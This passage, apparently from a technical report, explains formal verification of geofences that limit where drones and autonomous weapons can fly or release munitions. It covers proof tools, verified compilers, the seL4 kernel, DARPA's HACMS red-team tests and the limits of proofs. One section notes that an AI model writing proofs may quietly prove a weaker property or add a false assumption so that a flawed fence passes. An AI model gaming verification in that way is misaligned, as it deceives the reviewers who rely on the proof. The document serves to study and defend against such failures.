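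A tool called PRECiSA calculates the error bounds and automatically writes the C code from the PVS model, which avoids mistakes like the shortened loops. Another tool, Frama-C, turns the code and its specification into mathematical statements that together imply the code is correct, and the researchers proved these in PVS. For coordinates within 1,000 units of the origin, PRECiSA calculates that the error in the difference between two coordinates is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹². If the units are metres, the zone in which the program returns a warning is far thinner than an atom.

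Warnings can still be common, because receivers report rounded positions. Suppose the receiver and the fence both use whole centimetres on the same grid, the area is 2 kilometres across, and the fence has five corners. Each coordinate then has about 200,000 possible values, and the program returns a warning whenever the vehicle's east or north coordinate equals that of a corner. If positions are spread evenly over the area, this happens on about one check in 20,000, or about once every half hour at ten checks a second.

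To enforce a release limit, the program can refuse release whenever it gets a warning and check again a tenth of a second later. A monitor enforcing a movement limit should instead wait for the next position, because cutting the motors at the first warning would bring down a healthy drone every half hour. The designer has to add the distance flown during the wait to the margin.

### Motion between checks

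Some proofs also cover the vehicle's movement. Balachandran and colleagues proved in PVS that a limit on a rotorcraft's approach speed keeps it from crossing the fence's edge. The proof assumes almost continuous position updates and negligible position error. Their margin allows for gaps between updates and for position error, but those allowances come from ordinary calculation rather than the proof.

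Researchers funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory proved a result about an algorithm that predicts whether a fixed-wing aircraft will leave a keep-in zone and selects a manoeuvre that keeps it inside. In their model of a turn, sideways acceleration builds up steadily as the aircraft rolls into its bank, whereas a simpler model treats the turn as a perfect circle from the start. Their model also allows for uncertainty in the aircraft's characteristics.

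In the earlier example, a one-second roll into the turn added up to 40 metres to the fixed-wing aircraft's margin. If the turn builds up steadily, the aircraft turns half as far during that second as it would at full bank, so the roll adds only about 20 metres.

The team checked its theorems in Coq, another theorem prover, and assumed one geometrical fact without proof, that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. It also flew the algorithm on an autonomous aircraft. The flight software included extensions for behaviour that the aircraft's model does not fully determine, so the proof of the basic algorithm may not cover all of that software.

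Weapons with learned controllers need a result that does not depend on how the controller behaves. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the main controller as a black box. Their tool, Plaidypvs, extends PVS to hybrid programs, which combine a computer's separate steps with a vehicle's continuous motion. They proved a general rule for the simplex architecture, in which a monitor can hand control to a backup. According to this rule, the vehicle always stays inside the fence if three conditions hold:

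1. The flight starts inside the fence, and either the monitor's test passes or the backup could already take over safely.
2. Whatever the main controller does between two checks, the vehicle stays inside. If the monitor's test then fails, the vehicle is in a state that the backup can handle.
3. From any such state, the backup keeps the vehicle inside for as long as it runs.

If the system can return control to the main controller, a fourth condition requires the monitor's test to pass when control returns. This is the invariant argument for a monitor, but it includes the motion between checks, and a computer verifies the logic. An engineer still has to prove the conditions for each vehicle, but the second condition requires only a few facts about the main controller.

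Slagel and colleagues apply the rule to a fixed-wing aircraft in a circular fence. A learned controller flies the aircraft in an inner circle. When the monitor finds that the aircraft has left this circle, the backup turns it counterclockwise until it faces the centre and then flies it straight there. The proof assumes only that the learned controller cannot exceed a certain speed in the east-west direction or another in the north-south direction. It requires the following dimensions:

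```
width of outer ring     ≥  distance flown between checks
                           + 2 × turn radius
radius of inner circle  >  2 × (top speed east-west
                           + top speed north-south) / turn rate
```

Suppose the aircraft can fly at 30 m/s in any direction and turns at 0.327 radians (about 19 degrees) a second, and the program runs ten checks a second. The proof limits speed separately along two perpendicular axes, so it allows for 30 m/s along both at once, a combined speed of about 42 m/s. The outer ring then has to be about 264 metres wide and the inner circle more than 367 metres in radius, so the theorem applies only to a fence with a radius of more than about 630 metres.

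Some of this space is needed only because the backup always turns the same way. An aircraft flying clockwise along the inner circle therefore has to turn outwards first, and it moves two turn radii away before it comes back. A backup that could turn either way would need only about half the ring, but its proof would have more cases. The model leaves out wind, position error and altitude, and a real fence would need extra room for them.

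Attempting a proof can reveal a missing assumption. In another example, a drone must not get too close to the drone it is following. The researchers found during the proof that the interval between checks must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 30 to 20 m/s, the limit is two seconds.

A verified program can also check the output of an unverified one. *ICAROUS*, by Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, describes NASA software for unmanned aircraft in which a proved function calculates the ranges of safe manoeuvres. An unverified optimiser then picks the manoeuvre that best suits the mission, and another proved function checks that choice. If the optimiser finds no answer, the aircraft can still use a safe manoeuvre from the first function.

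### From source code to machine code

The proof by Moscato and colleagues stops at the C code, but the processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. An ordinary compiler contains a lot of code for making programs faster, and an error there could turn a correct fence program into a faulty one.

CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in Coq and proved correct there. Its theorem is that if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the source program permits all of the compiled code's observable behaviour. Observable behaviour includes inputs, outputs and whether the program finishes. A property of the source code such as "never permits release outside the zone" therefore also holds for the compiled code.

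The theorem applies only to source programs whose behaviour the C language defines. If a program for a fence with five corners reads a sixth, C does not define the result, and the theorem no longer limits what the compiled program may do. An engineer has to prove separately that this cannot happen. CompCert also preserves mistakes in the source, so the faulty one-dimensional fence that squared the distance would still be faulty after compilation.

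CompCert's correctness theorem covers floating-point arithmetic, which matters for a program that depends on error bounds. Some compilers can merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, or keep extra digits in intermediate results. Both changes alter the rounding, so an error bound calculated for the source code may not apply to the machine code. CompCert keeps the rounding that the source code specifies.

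In principle, an engineer could combine the two proofs, from the PVS model to C and from C to machine code. The combined proof would hold only if Frama-C and CompCert interpret the C program the same way. It also wouldn't cover the final steps, in which other tools turn CompCert's output into binary code and link it with the rest of the software.

### Why testing cannot replace proof

If a program fails at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it survives T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

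```
e^(−λT) = 0.05
T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ
```

A common target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. They also find that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen as engineers remove bugs, still require excessive testing.

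A weapon may not need a failure rate as low as an airliner's. If its users accept one breach in 10,000 missions, 30,000 test missions without a breach are enough evidence, and testers could run them in simulators. But the simulated missions would have to resemble real ones, and in principle the count restarts after every change to the software.

A designer might instead ask two teams to write the fence program separately and permit release only if both versions agree. As with an autopilot and its monitor, the gain is large only if the two versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli identify this independence as the approach's key assumption. It is doubtful because an input that is difficult for one programmer tends to be difficult for another. In PolyCARP, the Java and C++ versions both contained the condition that compared a direction with itself. The same team produced both, so they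 were less independent than versions from separate teams would be, but the example shows that a second version can repeat the first version's error.

### What a proof is worth in probability

A proof removes some causes of failure but leaves others, such as a wrong specification or an error in the tools. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) express this remaining doubt as a number. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, so its developers can claim only a certain failure rate. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in use.

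For a geofence, channel A can be the autopilot and channel B the proved monitor. A "demand" is a situation in which the vehicle will leave the fence unless at least one of them acts correctly. The fence fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and a perfect B never fails:

```
P(A fails and B fails)  ≤  P(A fails and B is imperfect)
                        =  P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
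```

The second line requires the two events to be independent. Whether B has a flaw is settled before the flight begins, while A's success depends on which demand arrives. If the probability that A fails on a random demand is already known, learning that B has a flaw does not change it. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would not be valid, because a difficult demand may defeat both at once. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, restates the bound as the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

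If the autopilot fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. A tester would need about 3,000 successful demands to support the autopilot's failure rate, and about 300,000 to show the combined figure directly.

The 1 per cent is a judgement rather than a measurement. It means that engineers who built and proved 100 monitors with the same care would expect one to contain a flaw that could cause a failure. They can base the estimate on the size of the program, the scope of the proof and the record of similar projects, though few such projects exist.

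Anyone who uses the bound also has to allow for doubts about both figures, which tend to be correlated when one company builds both the autopilot and the monitor. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developer was careful or careless. A careful developer's autopilot fails on 0.02 per cent of demands and its monitor has a 0.2 per cent chance of a flaw, while a careless developer's figures are 0.18 and 1.8 per cent. The averages are still 0.1 and 1 per cent, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, which is 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages.

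The word "imperfect" must cover every reason the monitor might fail to act. If the autopilot and monitor share a position sensor, a false reading can cause both to fail even if the monitor's program has no flaw. The bound must then include the chance of such a reading, which may be much higher than one in 100,000. The bound also covers only missed violations, so a monitor that cut the motors on every flight could meet it.

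Finally, the calculation assumes that demands arrive at random, in the same mix as in the tests. An enemy who has found a weakness in the autopilot can keep creating the situation that exposes it. The first factor is then close to 1, and the bound rises from one in 100,000 to 1 per cent, the chance that the monitor is imperfect. A record of successful tests loses its value against such an enemy, but a proof still holds as long as the attack does not break its assumptions, because it covers every input, including those an enemy would choose.

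### The cost of proof and the use of AI

Proof has been too expensive for most software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported about 11 person-years of proof work for about 8,700 lines of C, not counting general tools. At that rate, a fence program of 2,000 lines would take about two and a half person-years. A weapon programme could afford that, but the delay would matter if the code had to change during a war.

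Language models can now do some of the work of writing programs and proving them correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write programs that a computer could prove correct. The success rate was 82 per cent in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write more of it. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

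These figures do not give a new cost per line, because many of the tasks were short functions based on programming exercises, and each came with a finished specification. A fence program combines many such functions, and its designers have to work out the specification themselves. The results still suggest that the routine part of the work is becoming much cheaper, and models released since then may well do better.

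Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the prover accepts the proof only if every step is valid. If the model makes a mistake, the prover rejects the proof and the developer loses some time. ICAROUS treats its unverified optimiser the same way, accepting a manoeuvre only after a proved function has checked it.

The Pentagon's new rules for AI-written code rely mainly on human review. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers remain fully accountable for the result. Projects must also record which models they used.

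For a proved fence, the human reviewer could concentrate on the specification and the proof's assumptions. Both may fit on a few pages, while the code and its proof run to thousands of lines. The reviewer has to read those pages closely, because a model that cannot prove the intended property may prove a weaker one instead. For example, it may drop the requirement that the fence permit release inside the zone. If it adds a false assumption, such as that the position error is always zero, the prover will accept a fence that lets the weapon fire outside its area.

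## Protecting the fence program from the other software on board

A proof about a fence program assumes that nothing else changes the program or its data while it runs. This is a strong assumption on a weapon whose processor also runs radio drivers, camera software and a neural network, any of which may be faulty or controlled by an enemy.

The three-line fence permits release only between 8,000 and 12,000 metres, and the processor stores the result in memory as a one or a zero. If a faulty camera driver writes a one there, the weapon can fire at 20,000 metres. The proof remains valid because it covers only the value the three lines compute. Another program can also take up the processor time the fence needs. If the fence permits release and then does not run again for ten seconds, a weapon moving at 300 m/s travels 3 kilometres with the old permission still in force. Other software can also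 bypass the fence if it can signal the firing circuit or the control surfaces directly.

Starvation is easier to handle for a release limit. If each permission expires after a tenth of a second, the same weapon can travel only 30 metres before an old permission runs out. This doesn't work for a movement limit, because a monitor that never runs cannot turn the vehicle back.

### A separate processor or a shared one

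Safeguard, NASA's geofencing unit, avoids most of these problems by having its own processor and memory. A fence program can instead share a processor with other software and rely on the operating system to keep them apart. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which memory each program can use and when it runs, so a flaw in the kernel can break that isolation.

Mainstream operating systems are too large to prove correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that they have tens of millions of lines of code and that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. A microkernel contains only the code that cannot work outside it, and drivers and networking run as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with roughly 10,000 lines of C, and its first proof took about 11 person-years.

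| Threat or cost | Fence on a separate processor | Fence on a shared processor with a verified kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Other code overwrites the fence's memory | Impossible unless the link between the processors allows it | Impossible if the configuration forbids it and the proof's assumptions hold |
| Other code takes the fence's processor time | It can only flood the fence with messages | The kernel has to enforce time limits |
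| The kernel crashes | The fence keeps running | The fence stops too |
| Cost | Extra weight, power and wiring | Scarce expertise |

A second processor adds little protection if it accepts whatever the first one sends. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter had separate computers for its mission and its flight controls. Hackers testing it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, got into its computer system and from there easily reached the flight computer, according to the agency's *HACMS*.

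The verified kernel takes considerable expertise to use. Heiser, who works on seL4, calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. He writes that most successful deployments have involved its creators or several graduates of their university, although newer software built on seL4 is making it easier to use.

### What seL4's proofs establish

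The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what the specification allows. A property of the specification's behaviour therefore also holds for the code, as with the verified compiler CompCert. The theorem rules out crashes and buffer overflows in the code it covers.

Verifying the kernel does not guarantee that the fence program will run on time. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, prints a simplified specification of the kernel's scheduler, which selects the program to run next. The specification allows the scheduler to pick any program that is ready, or none. A scheduler that always picked the camera program over the fence program would satisfy this version.

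The integrity theorem matters most for a fence. A program on seL4 can act on something else only if it holds a capability, a kernel-controlled token that names an object and the permitted actions. An access policy lists what each component may do to the others. Klein and colleagues describe two results about it:

- No component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- Whatever a component does, it can modify only the data that the policy lets it modify.

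If the policy lets the learned software only send messages to the fence program, the learned software can change the fence program's message buffer and wake the program, but it cannot change the boundary, the code or the program's answer.

The confidentiality theorem is that a component cannot obtain another's data without permission. A leak could expose the key that authenticates the operator's commands, and an enemy with that key could send a new boundary, though the leak alone doesn't open the release path.

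These theorems hold only if the engineer sets up the access rights correctly. A system like Little Bird's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to configure reliably by hand. The CAmkES tool generates the configuration from a diagram of the components and their connections, and produces a proof that the result matches the diagram. A program then sets up these rights at start-up. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the proof about that program covered a precise model of it but not its code.

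Proving functional correctness alone took about 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser, and the whole collection of proofs now exceeds a million lines. Klein and colleagues put the work at 18 person-years for all the proofs specific to seL4 and two for the design and code. A comparable kernel without proofs took six, so verification made seL4 about 3.3 times as much work to build. By one estimation method, the highest level of conventional security certification would have cost more than twice as much as seL4 did. This comparison comes from seL4's own developers, but it shows that the cost of a verified kernel is not far outside the usual range for high-security software.

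A weapon maker would not have to repeat the kernel's proof. For a system whose safety follows from its architecture, Klein and colleagues estimate the remaining proof effort in person-weeks. The fence program would need its own proof. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which favours small programs. If the specification shrinks in proportion to the code, a 2,000-line fence would take about seven person-months, compared with two and a half person-years at a constant rate per line.

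### Where the kernel's proofs stop

Klein (2009) lists the original assumptions: the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware all work correctly. A later tool removed the compiler from this list on some processors by checking that the machine code matches the C code.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' current assumptions. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel remain unproved. The proofs also assume that the processor matches its formal model and has not been tampered with.

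Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a camera or network card write to memory without going through the processor's protection. A faulty device, or a malicious driver controlling one, could then overwrite the fence or the kernel. The proofs assume that there are no such devices or that none of them will do this. Many processors have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that none of the proofs covers this unit. Engineers can still use it, but they have to check its settings by other means.

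Timing effects limit only what the confidentiality theorem guarantees. One program's memory use changes what is in the processor's cache, and another program can detect the change because its own memory accesses become faster or slower. The kernel's model doesn't include these effects, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaks through them.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but small defects in every kind of unproved code around it. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) corrects a critical flaw in cache management on 32-bit Arm processors that could let a program with enough access rights crash the whole system. The flaw was in all previous versions, including verified configurations, and the proofs did not reveal it because they assume that cache management works. CAmkES does not give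 its components the necessary rights, so a fence built with it would not have been exposed.

### Processors and timing in 2026

Within the Arm family, the kernel's security proofs were once complete only for older, 32-bit processors. In 2026, engineers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, following the proofs of functional correctness and integrity, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. These security proofs are the first to cover virtual processors, which the kernel uses to run a guest operating system such as Linux, according to a talk abstract from the seL4 Summit (2026). That coverage matters for a weapon whose learned software runs on Linux. The proofs still cover only a single processor core, and Heiser describes work on several cores as unfinished.

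A newer version of the kernel, for mixed-criticality systems, limits each program to a budget of processor time within each period (Sillitoe, 2026, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*). In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds, and a network driver may interrupt it for at most 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver can therefore take at most a fifth of the processor's time, so the loop finishes in about 25 milliseconds even if an enemy floods the network. The same limits could protect a fence program.

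Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has proved the functional correctness of this version on RISC-V, an open processor design. It is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm under PROVERS, a DARPA programme. The announcement mentions no integrity proof for this version. In late 2026, a designer can therefore choose a configuration with proved isolation or one with proved code for time budgets, but apparently no single configuration has both.

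A budget is also useful only if the designer knows the longest time the fence and the kernel can take. Heiser reports that researchers have renewed the kernel's worst-case timing analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. The earlier analysis, for Arm, went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take.

Work on timing leaks is less advanced. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes new mechanisms meant to stop information from leaking back through timing when communication between components is supposed to be one-way. These mechanisms have not yet been formally verified.

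The kernel already has military users. Heiser says it runs in national security systems, which he doesn't name, and DARPA says it has applied the tools from its programme to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The best public evidence comes from two unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't show how well seL4 protects a weapon's release signal.

### The HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. It used two aircraft because only Boeing engineers could access the Unmanned Little Bird, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. Researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter that all of them could use, and the Boeing engineers then applied the tools to Little Bird, a full-sized, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

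At the start, a red team of hackers hired to attack the vehicles tested both the quadcopter and the Little Bird helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the quadcopter easily in several ways, and Little Bird within an hour. Klein and colleagues write that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

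The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. They first ran Little Bird's existing mission software unchanged on Linux, inside a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because all of it was still in one partition, but it let them split the software into isolated parts and replace the critical ones.

| | Quadcopter | Unmanned Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | seL4, with new communication and encryption software | seL4, with new communication, encryption and mission-management software |
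| Flight computer | New flight software on eChronos, a verified operating system | New outer control loop and input/output software |
| Left alone | Camera software on Linux | Camera software on Linux; VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system; the rest of the flight software |

DARPA says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The Boeing engineers kept VxWorks on the helicopter's flight computer because of its hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, sat between the flight computer and the outside world. The final Little Bird therefore used both remedies, a separate processor and a verified kernel controlling access to it.

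Most of the new code had weaker guarantees than the kernel. The engineers wrote it in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but does not ensure that a program computes the right answer. They also used automated tools to check properties of the architecture, such as whether the aircraft would act on a command from an unauthorized ground station. The tool that assembled the final system was mostly unverified.

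The red team came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS. According to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), the team attacked the quadcopter's software after each 18-month phase. It had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and final programs. Early tests focused on remote attacks, and later ones also started from non-critical software on board. The team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt Little Bird and failed to break in. It was then given full control of the camera's partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and could not break out of it.

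In February 2017, the engineers repeated the test in flight over Arizona, with people on board. One attack came from a compromised maintenance device on a USB port and tried to disable the camera. The other began in the camera software and tried to change the route so that the helicopter would violate simulated airspace restrictions. Both failed. The isolation between the partitions stopped the second attack, which is close to an attack on a movement limit.

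In August 2021, DARPA let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention try to hack the quadcopter. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that participants could do whatever they liked with the camera software, but none took over the drone. Its operators had disabled flight for safety, so the trial tested the barriers between programs but not control of a moving aircraft.

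### What a failed attack proves

The HACMS results are strong evidence that the rebuilding made the aircraft much harder to attack. The red team spent six weeks, or 240 hours at 40 hours a week, on software whose original version had fallen in less than an hour. It also had more information than most enemies would. This comparison had a skilled team and a known starting point, so it is stronger evidence than the DEF CON trial, for which Air Force Magazine gives neither the number of participants nor the time they spent.

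A failed attack shows only that those attackers did not find a way in during the time they had. Attackers choose their attempts and learn from them, so even a thousand failures at DEF CON would not show that the next attacker has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of getting in.

The hackers contributed mainly by testing the assumptions behind the proofs. Klein and colleagues say the trial served to uncover anything the researchers had missed, such as a flawed interface between components. The proofs did not establish DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. Klein and colleagues list only functional correctness as proved for a kernel that hosted a guest operating system, and they describe the link between the proofs and the security of the whole aircraft as informal. Their co-author Andronick warns more generally in *What's verified,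 what's not, and what does it mean?* that users need to know exactly what a proof covers and under which conditions.

The programme's requirements also accepted from the start that the aircraft could respond to radio jamming and floods of messages but could not prevent them. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring when either is used alone.

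Cofer and colleagues assume that a legitimate user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, and they argue that limiting such users in advance would be a mistake. HACMS therefore protected the operator's control of the aircraft from everyone else. A geofence on weapon release must block even an authentic command to fire outside the permitted area. The same partitions can enforce this limit, but the red team never tested that use.

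### A release path through the fence

The encryption component in the HACMS quadcopter is a good model for a release limit. It was the only component connected to the driver for the flight computer, so every command had to pass through it. In a weapon, the fence can likewise be the only component connected to the firing circuit.

Suppose an armed aircraft has five software components, each in its own partition: the learned software, the position driver, the radio component, the fence and the release driver. The learned software runs on Linux, and it navigates and recognises targets. Only the release driver can operate the firing circuit. The table shows every permitted message.

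| Sender | To the learned software | To the fence | To the release driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position driver | Position and velocity | Position and velocity | Closed |
| Radio component | Mission orders | Boundary before launch, abort afterwards | Closed |
| Learned software | – | Request to release | Closed |
| Fence | Closed | – | Permission |

A release takes four steps:

1. The learned software asks the fence for permission to release.
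2. The fence takes the latest position and velocity from the position driver and predicts where the munition will land.
3. If this point is inside the boundary by at least the margin, the fence sends a permission that expires after a tenth of a second.
4. The release driver operates the firing circuit only while it has a valid permission.

This design opens six of the 20 possible one-way channels between its five components. A computer can check that nothing bypasses the fence by removing the fence from the diagram and looking for any remaining path to the release driver. There is none, because only the fence can send to the driver. If the kernel enforces the diagram, the learned software cannot fire without the fence's permission, whatever faults or malicious code it contains.

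Small additions can undermine this protection. If the weapon must send video to its operator, the learned software needs a channel to the radio component, which also delivers the boundary to the fence. A flaw in the radio component might then let the learned software send the fence a false boundary that appears to come from the operator. The designer can prove that the radio component never relays such a message, or make the fence reject all boundary changes after launch. The second option is simpler and also prevents someone with a stolen key from changing the boundary during flight.

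Even when the fence program is isolated, other software can send it false data in a permitted message. The fence can calculate where a dropped munition will land from its own data, but for a loitering weapon that dives into its target, the target's position usually comes from the learned software, which might report a position inside the area while steering the weapon toward one outside. The fence can guard against this by ignoring the reported target and controlling the fuze. The weapon's own position approaches the point of impact during the final dive, so the fence can permit arming only once that position is inside the boundary by the margin. A weapon diving at a target outside the area would then hit it unarmed.

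The following channels all need to be closed, and the kernel's proofs deal with only some of them.

| Channel | Evidence that it is closed |
|---|---|
| Another program sends a signal to the release driver | Integrity proof and a proof of the configuration |
| Another program changes the fence's code, boundary or answer | Integrity proof and a proof of the configuration |
| A false request or repeated requests mislead the fence | Proof of the fence program |
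| Another program takes the fence's processor time | Time budgets, worst-case timing analysis and permissions that expire |
| A camera or other device writes directly to the fence's memory | Separate check of the unit that restricts devices |
| Another device on a shared cable signals the firing circuit | Inspection of the wiring, which should be a dedicated line |
| Someone loads a different fence program or configuration | Checks at start-up, outside the kernel's proofs |
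| A maintenance or debugging port gives access in flight | Removal or physical disconnection of the port |

If the firing circuit needs a continuous signal, a kernel crash stops the release driver and the weapon cannot fire. A designer can enforce a movement limit in the same way, by routing the steering commands through a monitor. But a kernel crash would stop both the monitor and the flight software, so the aircraft would still need a separate unit like Safeguard.

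The fence is also harder to protect if it shares a processor with learned software. Neural networks often run on several cores with an accelerator that writes directly to memory, and seL4's proofs cover neither multicore processors nor direct memory access. For most weapons, it would be better to run the learned software on its own fast processor and the fence and release driver on a small single-core one, connected by a cable that carries only requests. The small processor could run seL4 to separate the fence from its radio and position drivers, which handle outside data and are the most likely way in for an attacker.

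## Assumptions, data and hardware that the proof does not cover

Every theorem about a geofence is conditional on certain assumptions. If they hold, the weapon does not use force outside its area. One assumption is that other software does not interfere with the geofence program, and a verified kernel makes this more credible. The other assumptions remain, and any of them can be false even without enemy action. The table groups these gaps into five kinds.

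| Gap | Example on a fence |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The theorem concerns the weapon's position at release, but the user cares where the munition lands |
| Wrong input data | The user loads yesterday's boundary |
| Wrong model of the vehicle | A heavy payload makes the drone brake more slowly than the model assumes |
| Faulty tools or unproved code | The program that reads the boundary from a file drops the last corner |
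| Hardware that departs from its model | A memory chip changes one digit of the stored boundary |

### Specifications that miss the point

IronFleet, a research program that keeps copies of the same data consistent across several servers, has a machine-checked proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. The program contained code to discard duplicates, but it still passed verification after the researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers confirmed the finding but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the specified property differently.

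A release limit could have the same gap. If its specification requires only that the predicted impact point is inside the area when the program grants permission, a weapon could fire all 12 of its munitions on one permission and still satisfy the specification.

A specification can also fail to constrain the program. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes specifications with a final check that the program could never reach, so the check could never fail. Some of these errors had survived for years. In a geofence specification, a programmer might mean to assume that the position is above 8,000 and below 12,000 metres but swap the two inequality signs. No position satisfies that assumption, so the theorem holds for every program, including one that always permits weapon release.

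A prover can help find this mistake. The engineer asks it to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, from the same assumptions, and if the prover succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. Fonseca and colleagues also suggest breaking the program on purpose to see whether verification fails. Their tool made random changes to three IronFleet functions and needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to expose the missing requirement. A fence program is much smaller, so a developer could try every simple change, such as skipping an edge or reversing a comparison.

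A specification copied from an official document can still be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote verified checking programs, reports that independent reviewers found defects in both the specifications and the published standards. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint about two cryptographic libraries, lists 13 vulnerabilities that verification did not catch. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including one wrong constant.

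### The right program with the wrong number

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on flight VA241 and headed 20 degrees south of its planned course. According to Arianespace (2018), the company that operated the launch, both the rocket and its flight program "operated perfectly". The fault was that the rocket's inertial navigation units had been given the usual reference direction of 90 degrees instead of the 70 degrees this mission needed. The two satellites on board ended up in an orbit tilted by about 20 degrees instead of 3, and had to correct it with their own engines.

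Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) reports that the unusual setting was needed because one satellite had to leave the rocket at a right angle to the direction of flight. Standard quality checks missed the error, and Seradata attributes this to the rarity of such a change. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) says that the simulator test before each launch does not verify a few parameters because of their nature. A formal proof of the flight program would not have helped, since the program responded correctly to the value it received.

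An onboard fence might not have helped either, because if it had used the same navigation units, it would have calculated that the rocket was on course. An error of this kind of 20 degrees would put a weapon about 10 kilometres off course when it was 30 kilometres from its launch point.

People on the ground had a separate measurement. According to CNES's *During a launch*, the French space agency defines a corridor before each launch in which the rocket endangers nobody even if it has to be destroyed. Seradata reports that the agency's display showed the deviation early in the flight, and that nobody tried to destroy the rocket as it passed close to the town of Kourou. In *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, a question in the French parliament, Lachaud claimed that the rocket had flown over the town and that its flight program had received one check instead of the usual two. The research minister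 replied that the rocket had passed closer to the town than earlier launches but not over it, and that the procedures were the same as before. It is unclear whether the rocket left its corridor, so the safety officers may have been right to let it fly. A weapon's designer would have to decide in advance what the monitor does when two measurements disagree.

### Two swapped coordinates

Suppose the permitted area is a rectangle 8 to 12 kilometres east and 3 to 5 kilometres north of the launch point. The planning software writes each corner with east first, but the loading program on the weapon expects north first. The weapon therefore stores a rectangle 3 to 5 kilometres east and 8 to 12 kilometres north. A village at 4 kilometres east and 10 kilometres north is now in the middle of the permitted area.

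If the stored rectangle covers a village instead of the intended area, the program refuses every strike in the intended area and permits strikes on the village. Every theorem about the fence still holds, because the program tests the stored rectangle correctly, its rounding is harmless, the compiler has preserved its meaning and no other software can interfere with it.

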